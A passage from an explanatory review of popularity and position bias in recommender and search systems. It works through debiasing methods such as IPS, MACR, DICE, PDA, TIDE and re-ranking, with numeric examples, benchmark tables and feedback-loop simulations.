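| Whole list at once, no correction | 7.84 | – |
| Whole list at once, IPS | 7.89 | – |
| Comparing pairs of results, no correction | 8.23 | – |
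| Word matching, no clicks | 9.54 | – |
| Random order | 6.69 | – |

The corrections consistently improved click prediction, but their effect on the expert score was small and sometimes negative. Switching from separate results to pairs of results helped much more than any correction. When Hager and colleagues applied the corrections while training the language model itself, the effects were larger but no more reliable. IPS, for example, lowered the expert score of the whole-list version from 8.48 to 7.45.

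A model can get better at predicting clicks without getting better at ranking documents. If it accounts for people clicking more in slot 1, its click predictions will be more accurate even if it has no new information about the documents.

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Position bias is unlikely to have been absent, because four estimation methods found a strong and similar effect. Since the estimates agreed, Hager and colleagues also doubt that documents moved too little between slots to separate position from relevance. But all four methods assume that a slot affects only whether people look at a result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that documents probably moved for reasons the data don't show, rather than at random. Users may also behave in more complicated ways, such as trusting the top result or comparing it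 with its neighbours, though simple position corrections still helped somewhat in earlier simulations of more complicated behaviour.

The training and test data also differ. The models learned from the ten results that users received, while the experts graded documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of which were presumably much less relevant. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's existing ranker was also strong, which may have left little to learn from clicks on its results.

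Finally, experts and users may want different things. An expert grades how well a document matches a query, while a user may click on whatever helps with the task at hand. Even a perfect position correction would only recover what people would click on if they saw every result. The word-matching score beat every model trained on clicks, including models that received the same score as an input. Failure to correct for position would not easily explain so large a gap on its own, which suggests that the cause is either this mismatch between experts and users or the difference between training and test documents. Hager and colleagues call for data with both clicks and expert grades for the same queries, which would help separate the two explanations.

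## Models that separate liking from popularity

Inverse propensity scoring changes how much each click counts without changing the model's structure. Other methods give the model one part that accounts for an item's popularity and another that accounts for how much a particular user likes it. Most of them extend collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's taste from the behaviour of people with similar histories. Collaborative filtering itself exaggerates the popularity in its data, even before its recommendations have influenced anybody.

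### How a model exaggerates a hit

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained a standard model on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of the interactions in the data but filled more than 99.7% of the model's recommendation slots.

The model was matrix factorisation, the basic form of collaborative filtering. Like two-tower retrieval, it scores an item by taking the dot product of the user's list of numbers and the item's. With a few hundred numbers per item, the model cannot reproduce every detail of a table with thousands of users and items, so it keeps only the strongest patterns.

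Suppose one listener played a hit and a jazz song, and another played the same hit and a metal song. Singular value decomposition, the technique that Sinha and colleagues used, splits this small table into two patterns. The stronger one weights the hit, the jazz song and the metal song 2:1:1, matching their play counts. The weaker one gives the jazz and metal songs opposite weights. A model that keeps only the stronger pattern gives both listeners the same scores: 1 for the hit and 0.5 for each of the other songs. The hit had half of the plays but comes first in both listeners' lists. A model that keeps both patterns gives the jazz listener scores of 1 for the hit, 1 for the jazz song and 0 for the metal song, so the hit and the jazz song tie.

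Stopping the training early has a similar effect, because with the usual training methods a model learns the strongest pattern first. If the model has learned only half of the jazz–metal pattern, the jazz listener's scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the hit still ranks first. On MovieLens, Lin and colleagues found that models with shorter lists of numbers recommended more popular films, and so did models early in their training.

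In their tests of three models on three datasets, the strongest pattern in the predicted scores matched item popularity with a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means that the two are proportional. They also prove a lower limit for this match, assuming that popularity follows a power law, in which the item ranked g has interactions proportional to 1/g^α. For α above 2,

cosine ≥ √((2 − ζ(α))/ζ(2α)), with ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …

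At α = 3, the limit is 0.89. But this simple version applies only when α is above 2, in extremely skewed catalogues where the second most popular item has less than a quarter of the interactions of the first. A more general version also depends on how strong the first pattern is.

*Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (Lyubinin, 2025) drops the power-law assumption and shows that popularity may then be spread over several patterns. Suppose 100 jazz fans all play the same two jazz songs and 90 metal fans all play the same two metal songs. The strongest pattern contains only the jazz songs, and its cosine similarity with popularity is 0.74. Capturing popularity completely requires both of the first two patterns.

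This matters for the correction that Lin and colleagues propose, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss + β × (strength of the strongest pattern)².

In the jazz and metal example, a small penalty would lower the scores of the jazz songs but not those of the equally over-promoted metal songs. On the real datasets, where the first pattern closely matched popularity, the penalty reduced the share of popular items. As β increased, accuracy rose and then fell. Lin and colleagues explain this by the fact that popularity also carries useful information about quality.

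### Subtracting a popularity effect

Several methods from 2020 and 2021 give popularity its own place in the formula. In MACR, which Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) present in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, the score during training has three parts:

score = match × item effect × user effect.

The match measures how well the item suits the user. The other two parts lie between 0 and 1, and each also has to predict clicks by itself. The item effect therefore learns which items get many clicks from everybody, and the user effect learns who clicks a lot. For the final ranking, MACR subtracts what the score would be if the match had a fixed value c:

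ranking score = (match − c) × item effect × user effect.

A hit film might have a match of 5 and an item effect of 0.8, and a niche film a match of 6 and an item effect of 0.5. Without the user effect, which is the same for both, the training scores are 4.0 and 3.0, so the hit comes first. With c = 4, the ranking scores are 0.8 and 1.0, so the niche film comes first.

Popularity still affects the ranking after the subtraction. If both films had a match of 5, the hit would score 0.8 and the other film 0.5. With c = 7, their scores would be −1.6 and −1.0, and the hit would rank lower because of its popularity. The choice of c determines whether popularity helps an item, and by how much. On a set of news clicks, one version of MACR improved until c reached 29 and then got worse. The user effect multiplies all the scores in a person's list equally, so it cannot change their order and can only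 influence what the model learns during training.

### Learning interest and conformity separately

DICE, from Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, gives every user and item two lists of numbers, one for interest and one for conformity, and adds the results:

score = interest match + conformity match.

Models that separate liking from popularity can allow conformity to vary between people and between kinds of item. One person may buy a bicycle for its tyre size and another because it sells well, and the same person may follow the crowd on films but not on music.

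Click logs don't record why users clicked, so DICE compares items a user clicked with items the same user did not click. If someone clicked an obscure film and not a hit, DICE attributes the choice to interest, since conformity would have favoured the hit. If someone clicked the hit and not the obscure film, either interest or conformity could explain the choice, so DICE uses the pair to train the conformity part and the total score but not the interest part. Training starts with pairs that differ greatly in popularity, where this inference is most reliable, and gradually adds pairs closer in popularity.

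The reasoning fails if the user never had the chance to click the famous film, or skipped it after seeing it in a cinema. The missing click then looks like evidence of a strong interest in whatever the user clicked instead.

### Removing popularity and adding it back

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, argue that a recommender should stop popularity from distorting its estimate of taste but may still use it in the final ranking. Their method, PDA, trains with the formula

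score = match × (item's share of interactions at that time)^γ.

The model can attribute part of a hit's clicks to the popularity factor instead of attributing them all to the match between user and item. Zhang and colleagues tried values of γ between 0.02 and 0.25, which give the factor a mild effect. At γ = 0.1, a film with 100 times the interactions of another gets a factor only 1.6 times as large.

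After training, ranking by the match alone gives a version called PD. PDA instead multiplies the match by a forecast of popularity, raised to the power γ:

forecast = latest share + α × (latest share − previous share).

Suppose the same two films, the hit and the niche film, have matches of 5 and 6, and set γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The hit's share has dropped from 2% to 1%, so its forecast is 0.5%. The niche film's share has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%, so its forecast is 0.25%. The scores are 5 × 0.005^0.2 = 1.73 and 6 × 0.0025^0.2 = 1.81, so the niche film ranks first. With the latest shares instead of the forecasts, the hit would rank first, with 1.99 to the niche film's 1.73.

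Zhang and colleagues split each dataset by date, training on the first nine tenths of the period and testing on the last tenth. On Douban films, nDCG for the top 20 was 0.041 for plain matrix factorisation, 0.061 for PD and 0.075 for PDA. Multiplying plain matrix factorisation's scores by recent popularity raised its nDCG to 0.067, and showing everyone the same list of the latest period's most popular films reached 0.058. Much of PDA's gain therefore came from using recent popularity. The rest suggests that removing popularity during training also helped.

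### Keeping the part that reflects quality

PDA adds popularity back whether it comes from a good film or a passing craze. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, try to keep only the part that reflects quality. Their method, TIDE, assumes that quality stays constant while conformity depends on recent clicks:

score = tanh(quality + conformity) × match

conformity = item's sensitivity × sum of exp(−age of click/τ) over its past clicks.

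The tanh function keeps the popularity factor below 1. A new click has a weight of 1, and a click of age τ has a weight of 0.37. TIDE sets conformity to zero for the final ranking. Suppose a popular item has a quality of 0.3 and a conformity of 0.9, while a niche item has a quality of 0.5 and a conformity of 0.1. During training, the popularity factor is 0.83 for the popular item and 0.54 for the niche item. In the final ranking, the factors are 0.29 and 0.46, so the niche item ranks higher if both match the user equally well.

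The method needs popularity to vary over time. If a post gets a steady flow of clicks because it always occupies the top slot, its conformity hardly changes, and the model cannot separate conformity from quality. Zhao and colleagues support their assumption with the finding that many items get lower ratings when they are more popular. They attribute this to people following the crowd against their own taste. But a popular period may also bring in people whom the item suits less, even if its popularity influences nobody.

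Zhao and colleagues tested TIDE on clicks and ratings separately, and which version did better depended on the measure. On Douban, the version that kept conformity in the ranking predicted future clicks best, with an nDCG of 0.065 compared with 0.039 for plain matrix factorisation. It was worse at finding films that users would rate highly. Among the films each user had rated, 39% of its top three picks got a high rating, compared with 44% for the plain model and 46% for TIDE without conformity.

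They also write that adding popularity back made PDA worse than PD at this second task, but their results show this clearly on only one of three datasets. The learned quality correlated only weakly with average ratings, with a rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.13, though popularity did worse, at −0.06 to 0.04.

### The same method on two test sets

DICE raised nDCG on MovieLens by 28% when Zheng and colleagues introduced it, but it performed about the same as plain matrix factorisation when Zhang and colleagues tested it on their own datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the test sets. Zheng and colleagues sampled their test set so that popular and obscure films appeared about equally often, while Zhang and colleagues kept the popularity distribution of the original logs.

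Balancing the test data by popularity can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose 100 users each clicked one of two films, 90 of them the hit and 10 the niche film. A plain model recommends the hit to everyone and is right 90% of the time. A model corrected for popularity recommends the niche film to 40 users, including eight of the ten who clicked it, and the hit to the other 60, of whom 58 clicked it. It is right 66% of the time. If a researcher balances the test by keeping only ten of the 90 clicks on the hit, chosen at random, the plain model's accuracy drops to 50% and the corrected model's rises to about 72%.

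Neither score shows which model serves users better. If the hit got nine times as many clicks because nine times as many people saw it, the balanced test reflects people's tastes more closely. If everybody saw both films and most preferred the hit, the ordinary test does. Only a test on randomly shown items doesn't require assuming one or the other.

Lin and colleagues ran several methods on both kinds of test. The table gives each method's nDCG for the top 20 on Yelp reviews and on place visits recorded by the social network Gowalla.

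| Method | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, balanced | Gowalla, ordinary | Gowalla, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0416 | 0.0164 | 0.1182 | 0.0438 |
| MACR | 0.0404 | 0.0208 | 0.1107 | 0.0545 |
| PDA | 0.0437 | 0.0229 | 0.1283 | 0.0675 |
| Penalty on the strongest pattern | 0.0445 | 0.0254 | 0.1343 | 0.0703 |

MACR lost 3% on the ordinary Yelp test and gained 27% on the balanced one. On Gowalla it lost 6% and gained 24%. A company's decision to adopt MACR would therefore probably depend on which test results it read. On Yahoo's randomly shown songs, MACR raised nDCG from 0.667 to 0.671, and the penalty raised it to 0.679. These percentage gains are much smaller than those on the balanced tests, but they are not directly comparable because the datasets differ and researchers rank only a few songs per user on Yahoo.

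### Newer methods and stronger baselines

A 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues suggests that some of the early gains depended on weak baselines. They trained matrix factorisation with a softmax loss, which spreads a fixed total probability across all items instead of comparing items in pairs. This model had no correction for popularity, but its nDCG was higher than MACR's on all six datasets and higher than DICE's on five. The tests were balanced or nearly balanced, which should have favoured the corrected methods.

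TTEN takes less computation than MACR and DICE, and it also beat both on all six datasets. It takes an already trained model and normalises each item's list of numbers before ranking. In matrix factorisation, popular items' lists tend to have larger numbers overall, and so greater geometric length, which raises their scores for every user. Suppose a user's list is (1, 0), a hit's is (3, 4) and a niche item's is (2, 0). The hit scores 3 and the niche item scores 2. Dividing each item's list by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) for the hit and (1, 0) for the niche item, so the hit now scores 0.6 and the niche item scores 1. But normalising also removes any part of the hit's length that came from broad appeal.

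Graph models need a correction at a different point. They link users to the items they have interacted with, and then repeatedly update each user's numbers from the linked items and each item's numbers from the linked users. In LightGCN, a widely used version, each link has the weight

1/√(user's number of links × item's number of links).

If a listener has played a hit with 10,000 listeners and an obscure song with 100, the obscure song gets ten times the weight of the hit in that listener's numbers. But the hit contributes to 100 times as many listeners, so if all listeners are equally active, its total influence is still ten times that of the obscure song.

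*Causality-aware Graph Aggregation Weight Estimator for Popularity Debiasing in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this fixed formula with weights that a second neural network learns by estimating how likely each past interaction was. The method phases in the new weights gradually because the numbers they depend on are unreliable early in training. It did better than earlier corrections for graph models on three datasets.

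How much a graph adds to the problem seems to depend on how the model is trained. Wei and colleagues found that plain LightGCN placed a relevant item in the top 20 less often than matrix factorisation on four of five balanced tests. When Zhu and colleagues trained both models with the softmax loss, LightGCN had the higher nDCG on all six datasets.

Weights can also depend on who interacted with an item. Suppose two people watched the same obscure film, and one has watched 2,000 films while the other has watched only three. The first person's history connects the film to many others, so it gives the model more to learn from. A training scheme could therefore give the most weight to very active users with obscure tastes, instead of boosting every interaction with an obscure item equally. But a few enthusiasts could then determine what the model learns about these items for everyone else.

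### When accuracy and popularity bias both improve

Papers often report that a method made recommendations both more accurate and less focused on popular items. This is possible even when the test clicks are as skewed toward popular items as the training data, because uncorrected models recommend popular items more often than their share of the logged interactions would justify. When the top 20% of items have 86.3% of the interactions but get 99.7% of the recommendation slots, giving some of those slots to other items can increase accuracy.

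Zhang and colleagues tested PD, a model that separates liking from popularity, by dividing items into ten groups with the same total number of past interactions, from a few very popular items to many obscure ones. Plain matrix factorisation recommended the popular groups far more often than the obscure ones, while PD spread its recommendations more evenly and was more accurate. Because the test data still favoured popular items, these results are good evidence that PD undid some of the exaggeration of popularity.

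On a balanced test, improvements in accuracy and fairness are partly the same result. Obscure items make up most of the clicks in such a test, so a model that recommends them more often will usually score higher. Zhu and colleagues treat a higher score on their balanced tests as a gain in both accuracy and fairness, even though their corrections made recommendations of popular items less accurate.

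Wei and colleagues provide more convincing evidence for MACR. On news data, they measured how often each story reached the test users who had clicked it. The most popular stories improved most on this measure, even though MACR recommended them less often overall, so it must have sent them to fewer uninterested readers. Because the measure is calculated separately for each story, the gain cannot come from the balanced test set having a different mix of popular and obscure stories.

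## Re-ranking lists to include less popular items

Separating how much users like an item from how popular it is usually requires retraining the model. Re-ranking avoids this by weighing each candidate's predicted relevance against its popularity when choosing the final list. In *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri (2020) used this method to pick ten items from 100 candidates.

### A penalty on popularity

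The simplest method subtracts a penalty based on the logarithm of an item's popularity:

ranking score = predicted relevance − λ × log₁₀(past views).

The weight λ sets how much relevance the operator will give up for a less popular item. At λ = 0.1, a film with ten times the views of another needs 0.1 more predicted relevance to tie with it. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 to 1,000 views lowers a film's score as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

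Suppose a recommender has 15 candidates for a ten-slot list. Ten are popular films with 10,000 views each and predicted relevances that fall from 0.90 to 0.72 in steps of 0.02. Five are niche films with 100 views each and predicted relevances of 0.71, 0.65, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.47. In the test data, the user watched the first, fourth and eighth popular films. The catalogue has 100 films, and all other users get the ten popular ones.

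| Weight λ | Positions of niche films | nDCG | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.82 | 10% |
| 0.04 | 7 | 0.81 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 1, 5 and 9 | 0.46 | 13% |

Adding the first niche film barely lowers accuracy, because it replaces a film the user didn't watch. The larger weight pushes the eighth popular film off the list and moves the other two down, so accuracy falls by almost half.

But the user may never have come across the niche films. If this user would also have liked the best of them, the true nDCG is 0.68 without a penalty, 0.81 at the small weight and 0.78 at the large one. Abdollahpouri points out that tests on stored data count any recommendation missing from the user's records as a failure, so they probably overstate how much promoting obscure items reduces accuracy.

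*From Insight to Intervention* (2026) tests a variant that divides each item's score by 1 + α × (item's popularity/most popular item's popularity). At α = 1, the most popular item loses half its score, while an item with a hundredth of its popularity loses only 1%. The variant therefore demotes the most popular items but barely changes the order of the rest.

### A bonus for the missing group

The method called xQuAD comes from web search. Someone who types "apple" may mean the fruit or the company, so a search engine does well to include pages about both. Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2019), in *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking*, apply the idea to two groups of items, popular and long-tail. The re-ranker fills the list one slot at a time, each time choosing the item with the highest score:

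score = (1 − λ) × predicted relevance + λ × group bonus.

In the basic version, the group bonus is the share of the user's history that belongs to the item's group, and it drops to zero once the list contains an item from that group.

With the same 15 films, λ = 0.2, and a user whose history is 70% popular and 30% niche, the best popular film takes the first slot, which ends the bonus for popular films. The best niche film scores 0.8 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.628. This falls between the sixth popular film (0.640) and the seventh (0.624), so the niche film takes the seventh slot. The niche bonus then ends too, and no other niche film enters the list. Raising λ to 0.5 moves the niche film to second place but still doesn't add another. If only 10% of the user's history were niche, the film would enter in tenth place at λ = 0.2.

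A "smooth" version reduces the bonus gradually as a group fills more of the list, so it can promote several long-tail items.

### Matching the user's own mix

Calibrated popularity, which Abdollahpouri also developed, scores the list as a whole. It divides items into three groups: the most popular ones that together account for 20% of all ratings, the least popular ones that account for another 20%, and the middling ones between them. It then looks for the list with the highest value of

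(1 − λ) × total predicted relevance − λ × mismatch.

The mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mix of groups in the user's history and the mix in the list:

mismatch = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q/m),

where p is a group's share of the history, q is its share of the list and m is the average of the two. It is zero when the mixes are identical.

For the user whose history is 30% niche films, a list of ten popular films has a mismatch of 0.169. The mismatch drops to 0.047 with one niche film, 0.010 with two and zero with three. Each replacement lowers relevance more than the last (by 0.01, then 0.09, then 0.17) and reduces the mismatch less. The best list therefore contains one niche film at λ = 0.5, two at λ = 0.8 and all three only when λ is above about 0.95. Checking every possible list from a real catalogue would take too long, so the re-ranker again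 fills one slot at a time.

Unlike a penalty, calibration can also add popular items for someone who likes them. But using only three popularity groups is coarse. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* that the mismatch score can be the same whether a list is too popular or too obscure, and that it ignores differences within a group. They compare percentiles instead. If half of the items in a user's history have fewer than 500 past interactions, half of the recommendations should too.

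By this measure, their uncorrected model recommended items that were less popular than the ones in users' histories on three of four datasets, including two from MovieLens, so a uniform popularity penalty would have increased the mismatch. In Abdollahpouri's tests on MovieLens, by contrast, the most popular group of items had 20% of the ratings but got about 60% of the recommendations. The two studies used different models, so an operator needs to check whether a particular model recommends items that are too popular or not popular enough before correcting it. Schirmer and colleagues estimate the error for each user and adjust the model's internal activations in the opposite direction, which can shift a list toward either more or less popular items.

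### Measured trade-offs

The loss in ranking accuracy from including obscure items depends on how many good ones are available. On reviews from the consumer site Epinions, Abdollahpouri and colleagues had to accept a 10% loss in nDCG to recommend about 15% of the long-tail items to at least one user. On MovieLens, they matched or exceeded that coverage with a loss of 0.2%. They attribute the difference to the sparser Epinions data, which make it harder to find a long-tail item that suits a given user. They had removed items with very few ratings, so these results don't cover the most obscure items in either catalogue.

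*EquiRate* (Gulsoy, Yalcin and Bilge, 2025) benchmarked the three methods, with one weight each, on top of the same model. It also included FA\*IR, which reserves a minimum share of slots for long-tail items. In the table, "tail share" is the average share of long-tail items in a user's list, and "tail coverage" is the share of all long-tail items that appear in at least one list.

| Method | MovieLens nDCG | Tail share | Tail coverage | Yelp nDCG | Tail share | Tail coverage |
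|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking | 0.620 | 29.5% | 15.0% | 0.046 | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Log penalty | 0.620 | 30.2% | 15.8% | 0.055 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| xQuAD | 0.568 | 63.0% | 17.1% | 0.047 | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Calibrated popularity | 0.434 | 17.9% | 16.5% | 0.048 | 22.1% | 0.9% |
| FA\*IR | 0.403 | 12.4% | 21.5% | 0.036 | 25.6% | 0.4% |

On MovieLens, xQuAD more than doubled the share of recommendations that came from the long tail, but tail coverage, the share of long-tail items recommended to at least one user, rose by only two percentage points. On Yelp, long-tail items made up half of each list, but tail coverage fell to a seventh of its earlier level, evidently because the re-ranker was recommending the same few obscure businesses to everyone. An operator who looked only at individual lists would think the correction had worked.

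Some of these figures should be read with caution. A popularity penalty should not remove long-tail items, as it apparently did on Yelp. The MovieLens accuracy scores are also unusual, because about 70% of the original recommendations were films the user had already rated, compared with 46% with calibrated popularity. Replacing a film the user has rated with one they haven't automatically lowers nDCG, even if the new film is a better suggestion, so part of the drop from 0.620 to 0.434 may not reflect worse recommendations.

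*From Insight to Intervention* varied the strength of each correction and plotted nDCG against coverage and the Gini index. The re-rankers, which chose from 250 candidates, often lost a lot of accuracy for slight gains in fairness. A method that adjusts the parts of the model most associated with popularity did better on MovieLens and beer reviews. On Yelp, the variant that divides by popularity gave more even exposure than this method but lowered nDCG more.

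The choice of re-ranker can matter more than the choice of model. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compares three re-rankers that each choose ten items from a model's top 25. For a model that recommends what similar users liked, nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.496 before re-ranking. One re-ranker left it at 0.496, and the other two lowered it to 0.336 and 0.189. The results were similar for the other three models.

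### Who gains

Abdollahpouri tuned several re-rankers to nearly equal precision, then compared their effects on users and on the items' creators (directors for MovieLens, artists for the music site Last.fm). One of the re-rankers, discrepancy minimisation, sets a target for how often each item should appear and assigns recommendations to match those targets as closely as possible.

On MovieLens, coverage was 19% without re-ranking, 28% with calibrated popularity, 38% with xQuAD and 52% with discrepancy minimisation. But calibrated popularity matched users' histories much more closely, cutting the average mismatch from 0.37 to 0.15, while the other two methods reduced it to about 0.30. Users with niche tastes had the worst mismatch before re-ranking, and calibrated popularity served them better than the other methods did. On Last.fm, calibrated popularity had both the highest coverage and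 the lowest mismatch.

Calibrated popularity also brought the exposure of directors and artists closest, on average, to their share of the ratings. The least popular directors, however, did better under discrepancy minimisation. Their gain may still have been small, because that method raised coverage partly by showing many obscure films to very few people. Makers of little-known items need their work to appear more than once to benefit. Most of them gain nothing if a re-ranker keeps choosing the same few obscure items, as xQuAD seems to have done on Yelp.

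Matching a list more closely to someone's history doesn't necessarily make the list better, because past recommendations helped shape that history. If a recommender has shown a jazz fan mostly hits for years, the fan's history will contain mostly hits, and so will a list calibrated to it.

### Forty music listeners

In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) asked 40 Spotify users, recruited through mailing lists, what they thought of re-ranked song lists. The researchers built a profile of each user from their top 50 songs and Spotify's recommendations of similar ones. Each participant received three lists of 25 songs in random order: one from an ordinary model, one re-ranked with calibrated popularity and one re-ranked with FA\*IR. Participants listened to previews, chose five songs from each list that they might add to a playlist, and filled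 in a questionnaire.

The ordinary lists contained no long-tail songs. Calibrated popularity, at λ = 0.99, raised the long-tail share to 28% and the share of the most popular songs from 6% to 14%. FA\*IR raised the long-tail share to 81%.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the lists (p = 0.73), and neither did satisfaction with the five chosen songs. This is encouraging, but 40 people are too few to rule out a modest loss of satisfaction. The statistical test also treated the 120 sessions as coming from 120 different people, which probably made it less likely to detect a difference than comparing each listener's three answers.

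Listeners noticed that the FA\*IR songs were less popular and less familiar. In Ungruh and colleagues' statistical model of the answers, familiarity made a list seem better but reduced listeners' sense that it had introduced them to new music and broadened their taste. This sense of discovery strongly predicted satisfaction. FA\*IR's unfamiliar songs may therefore have increased discovery but made the lists seem worse, with little net effect.

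Calibrated popularity changed none of the listeners' measured perceptions. The average overlap implies that about 16 of its 25 songs were also on the ordinary list, compared with about six for FA\*IR, so listeners had fewer changes to notice. A trial of calibrated popularity at the broadcaster TV 2 also found no harm to engagement.

Two features of the study probably favoured obscure songs. Participants were looking for new music, whereas people who want background music may care more about familiarity. The sample also contained 19 listeners with niche tastes, 21 with mixed tastes and none with mainstream tastes, so the study can't show how mainstream listeners would react to a list in which four-fifths of the songs are obscure.

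### New users and language models

xQuAD and calibrated popularity rely on the user's history, which a new user doesn't have. A language model might fill the gap by reading a short profile of the user and a description of each item. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems*, tested this on a catalogue of 49,157 films, with three random samples of 500 users whom they treated as new. A first model fetched the 1,000 films whose descriptions best matched the profile, and a second read the profile together with each film's title, genres and tags and scored the match.

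A list of the most popular films put at least one relevant film in the top ten for 26.8% of users. The re-ranker did so for only 0.8%, worse than the 2.3% for a random list. Its scores for relevant and irrelevant films were almost the same, and only three different films ranked first across all 500 users' lists. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii inspected 50 errors and found that the most common cause was shallow keyword matching, such as recommending generic action films tagged "thriller" to someone who wanted psychological thrillers.

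Popularity does well here because, without information about a person, the best guess is whatever the most people like. If 30% of people like a hit and 2% like a niche film, the hit is 15 times as likely to please a stranger. The niche film is the better suggestion only if the system knows enough about the user to estimate a more than 30% chance that they will like it. Tests based on past ratings, like this one, also favour popular items.

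Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii attribute most of the re-ranker's failure to retrieval. The 1,000 candidates contained only 30.9% of the relevant films, and the re-ranker could not recommend films outside that set. But a perfect re-ranker could still have put a relevant film in the top ten for at least 30.9% of users, which is more than popularity ranking achieved, so poor scoring must also have contributed. With only 200 candidates, the re-ranker's success rate rose to 2.5%, perhaps because there were fewer irrelevant films to rank too highly.

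The paper's comparison with other retrieval methods is unreliable. It reports that 200 randomly chosen films contained 60.9% of the relevant ones, but a random draw of that size from the whole catalogue should contain about 0.4%.

Retrieval limits the other re-rankers too. Ungruh and colleagues had to fetch 5,000 candidates per listener to be sure they included enough long-tail songs. Combining retrieval methods can also help. When Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii added a keyword search, the share of relevant films among 200 candidates rose from 10.9% to 23.4%.

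Their re-ranker had only 22 million parameters and was trained on web searches, so its failure is weak evidence about today's large language models. Larger models don't remove the trade-off, though. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) tested recommenders built on Qwen-max and Llama and found that simple popularity corrections gave inconsistent results. In *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026), some existing corrections lowered popularity bias on MovieLens more than the paper's own method did, but severely reduced accuracy.

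## Simulations in which the recommender retrains on its own output

Most of the re-ranking results above come from scoring one set of lists against one stored dataset. A working recommender makes new lists every day, and users' responses become training data for the next model, so a correction that helps on the first day may help less on the hundredth. Outside researchers can rarely follow a real platform for that long, so they simulate the feedback loop.

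A typical simulation starts with a record of what each user likes, either invented or based on real ratings. A model trains on part of this record and recommends a list of items to each user. A rule written by the researchers determines which items the users pick. The picks join the training data, the model retrains, and the cycle repeats for tens or hundreds of rounds. If the researchers invented the users' tastes, they can measure how well the recommendations match those tastes. But the results may depend heavily on the rule for picking items, which is an assumption.

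### Uniformity, popularity and who bears the cost

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items each round. In every round, each user picked the item, among those they had not yet picked, with the highest

known value × 1/rank^0.8.

An item in tenth place therefore had to be 6.3 times as attractive as the one in first place to be chosen. Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices and matrix factorisation with random lists and with ideal lists ordered by each item's true value to the user.

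Chaney and colleagues measured uniformity by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating the Jaccard index, the number of items both had picked divided by the number either had picked. If two users have picked ten items each and share five, the index is 5/15 = 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that ideal lists produced. When the models trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When the models retrained every round, all four made users more alike than ideal lists did, without a matching gain in the value users received.

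Users who received less value also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues conclude that uniformity can harm people with unusual tastes. But the correlation doesn't prove that uniformity caused the loss, because a model that represents such a person badly may both recommend the wrong items and push them towards other people's choices.

Users can behave alike without concentrating their attention on a few items. If ten groups of listeners each share a different playlist, people within a group hear the same songs, but many songs still have an audience. In simulation, matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users about equally uniform, but matrix factorisation spread their choices less evenly across items.

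*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from a million real ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. For 20 rounds, simulated users picked films from their recommendation lists and were more likely to pick those ranked higher. The average popularity of the recommended films rose and coverage fell for the algorithms tested, most strongly for a form of matrix factorisation.

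Women had given only a quarter of the ratings, so men's ratings dominated the initial average mix of genres. The women's recorded mix moved towards that average and ended up further from its starting point than the men's did. Only the records changed, not anyone's taste, but later models train on those records. Part of the difference may be because the women had fewer ratings each, 144 on average compared with 174 for the men, so 20 added films would equal 14% of a woman's original record and 11% of a man's.

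### When interests change with exposure

Recommendations may also change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated one user whose interest in an item changed each time the system showed it. An interest of 0 gave a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 1 gave 73%. For an item with the strongest reinforcement the simulation allowed, a click raised interest by 0.01 and a missed click lowered it by 0.01. At an interest of 1, each showing raised interest by an average of 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.0046, which made the next click more likely. At an interest of −1, each showing lowered interest by the same average amount.

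Jiang and colleagues call a feedback loop degenerate if a user's interests eventually move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens to the user's interest in any item the system keeps showing. Roughly, interest above some level must always have a chance of rising further, and interest below that level must always have a chance of falling further. Under these conditions, the recommender can only change how fast interest drifts, unless it stops showing the item.

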